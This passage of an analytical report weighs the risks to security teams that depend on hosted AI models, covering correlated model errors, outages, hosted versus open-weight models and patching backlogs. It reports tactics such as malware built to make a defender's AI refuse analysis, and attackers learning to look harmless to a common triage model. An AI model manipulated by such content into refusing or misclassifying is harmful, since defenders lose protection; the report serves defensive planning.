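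An attacker also needs enough capacity to attack so many weakened targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites earlier research in which skilled people took about three weeks to turn a typical flaw into a working exploit. The paper argues that AI could end this labor shortage. If so, one failure shared by 1,000 organizations would be worth much more to an attacker than when people had to carry out each attack.

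### Different models, same mistakes

Using several providers protects defenders less if the providers' models make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

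Suppose two models each misjudge 8% of a SOC's 2,000 alerts. If their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge about 13 of the same alerts (0.64%). If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, that number rises to 80 (4%). An attacker who learned how to look harmless to one popular model might then get past many teams, including some that check one model's answers with another.

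Similar models also have advantages for defenders. In the same example, the two models would disagree on 8% of alerts, compared with about 15% if their mistakes were independent, so switching to the second model would disrupt the team's work less. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, defenders also benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If an attacker's model resembles the defender's, the defender has a better chance of being the first to find the flaws the attacker would find.

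Neither study tested models on security alerts, so the 50% overlap is only an illustration. A team can measure its own overlap by running two models on old alerts and counting the mistakes they share.

### Can an attacker time an attack to a failure?

Attackers already choose moments when defenders are weak. In 2021, the FBI and CISA warned that ransomware groups were striking on weekends and holidays, when few staff are at work. Within days of the CrowdStrike failure, criminals sent out fake repair files. There is no well-documented case of an attacker timing a break-in to an AI outage, but doing so would require little change to these tactics.

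An ordinary outage of three hours gives an attacker little time, only 2.5% of a five-day attack like the one on Hugging Face. The outage would be more useful to an intruder who was already inside the network and waiting for the right moment to take a quick, noisy step, such as encrypting files for ransom.

A government order can give an attacker much longer, as the 19-day loss of Fable 5 showed. That model was too new for many teams to depend on it, but attackers could plan around the withdrawal of an established one. If the provider announced the withdrawal publicly, attackers would learn of it as soon as customers did.

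Attackers may also be able to trigger refusals deliberately. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, reports that some malware now contains material meant to make a defender's AI refuse to analyze it. WWT sells help with this problem, so its account needs independent confirmation. If the tactic spreads, teams will have another reason to analyze malware with a self-hosted model whose refusals they have tested.

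### The case for central providers

Hosted providers can watch for misuse and stop it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. The company banned the group's accounts and warned the victims, though the attackers had already broken into a few of the organizations. UK AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once it has published the weights.

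The best hosted models are also far ahead at the hardest work. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network's designers reviewed its security and didn't plant any route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April, the best model had completed AISI's older, weaker network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

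The test doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company so easily. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The main argument for central providers depends on those safeguards, because they let vetted defenders use such a model to test their own networks while limiting most criminals to weaker ones.

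This advantage is temporary. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind on security tasks, attackers could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. UK AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability, so catching up could take longer.

The size of the gap between hosted and open models also determines how much a defender loses when its access is cut off. Because hosted models are better, a team that falls back on an open model loses its lead, but it still has roughly the same tools as the attacker. Only a team with no fallback would be worse equipped than the attacker.

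Defenders can stop many attacks without advanced AI. The NCSC says that the AI-driven attacks it has seen exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly all of them. It adds that future attack software may be harder to detect.

Companies can also find flaws without the most advanced models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that the security company Aisle, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Claude Mythos Preview found one. The sample is small and from a single program, and Aisle sells its system, but the result supports the view that good surrounding software can make up for a weaker model.

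### Finding flaws and fixing them

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total of about 48,000 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a steady 1.4% share means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Google's figures also show exploitation growing by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Cisco Talos found slower growth, with additions to CISA's list of flaws used in attacks rising 37% while published flaws rose 105%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). CISA's list is much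 shorter than VulnCheck's, which may explain part of the difference.

All three measures show more exploitation, but none suggests that attackers are using most of the flaws AI finds. According to VulnCheck's July figure, attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Counts of exploit code posted online can overstate the threat because fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a major flaw becomes public, as Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*.

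Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to software maintainers. If those 217 fixes took the seven months since Glasswing began, fixing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years. The pace is probably faster than that, because many reports are recent and maintainers may fix a flaw before the ledger shows it.

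Losing hosted AI makes little difference to a defender that is slow to fix the flaws it finds. In the earlier model, both sides found 90 of 100 flaws and the defender fixed everything it found, so halving the defender's ability raised the attacker's usable flaws from 9 to 49.5. If the defender fixes only 4% of what it finds, roughly the share in Anthropic's ledger, the attacker has about 87 usable flaws before the loss and 88 after it.

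A well-organized defender loses more when it is cut off from a model. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that nine public bodies spent a total of £13,000 on AI use while searching for weaknesses for a month, and that they fixed every critical one they found. A team that can use a model to improve its security within weeks would leave real gaps open for longer if it lost the model for a month.

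Faster patching may also increase dependence on AI. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Even a one-day outage would affect a team that uses AI to write and test patches at that speed. Once a system is off the internet, however, keeping it off requires no AI.

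### Who would lose most, and when

The harm depends on the task and on how long the loss lasts. These are judgments based on the evidence above, for a team with no tested fallback:

| Task | A few hours | Several days | Several weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a live attack | Serious if the intruder is still active | Severe, because the attack may be over before AI returns | Severe for each new attack |
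| Sorting alerts | A backlog the team can clear | Many alerts go unread | A real attack may go unnoticed |
| Finding flaws | Negligible | Small if known flaws are already waiting for repair | Larger for teams that fix flaws quickly |
| Writing and testing fixes | Usually small | Serious if attackers are already using the flaw | Serious, as unfixed flaws pile up |

The most exposed defender is probably a medium-sized organization that uses one hosted model to sort most of its alerts and no longer has enough analysts to do the work by hand. Customers of a monitoring firm that depends on one model face the same danger, possibly without knowing it. Large technology companies can usually afford several models and the staff to run them.

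Very small organizations lose little directly, because many don't use AI for security. They may still suffer if the people who maintain their software can't produce fixes. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small organizations, local governments and volunteer programmers may never receive much of AI's defensive benefit, even if defensive tools improve faster than offensive ones. These groups would probably benefit more from a cheaper open model and help with repairs than from guaranteed access to the most powerful hosted model.
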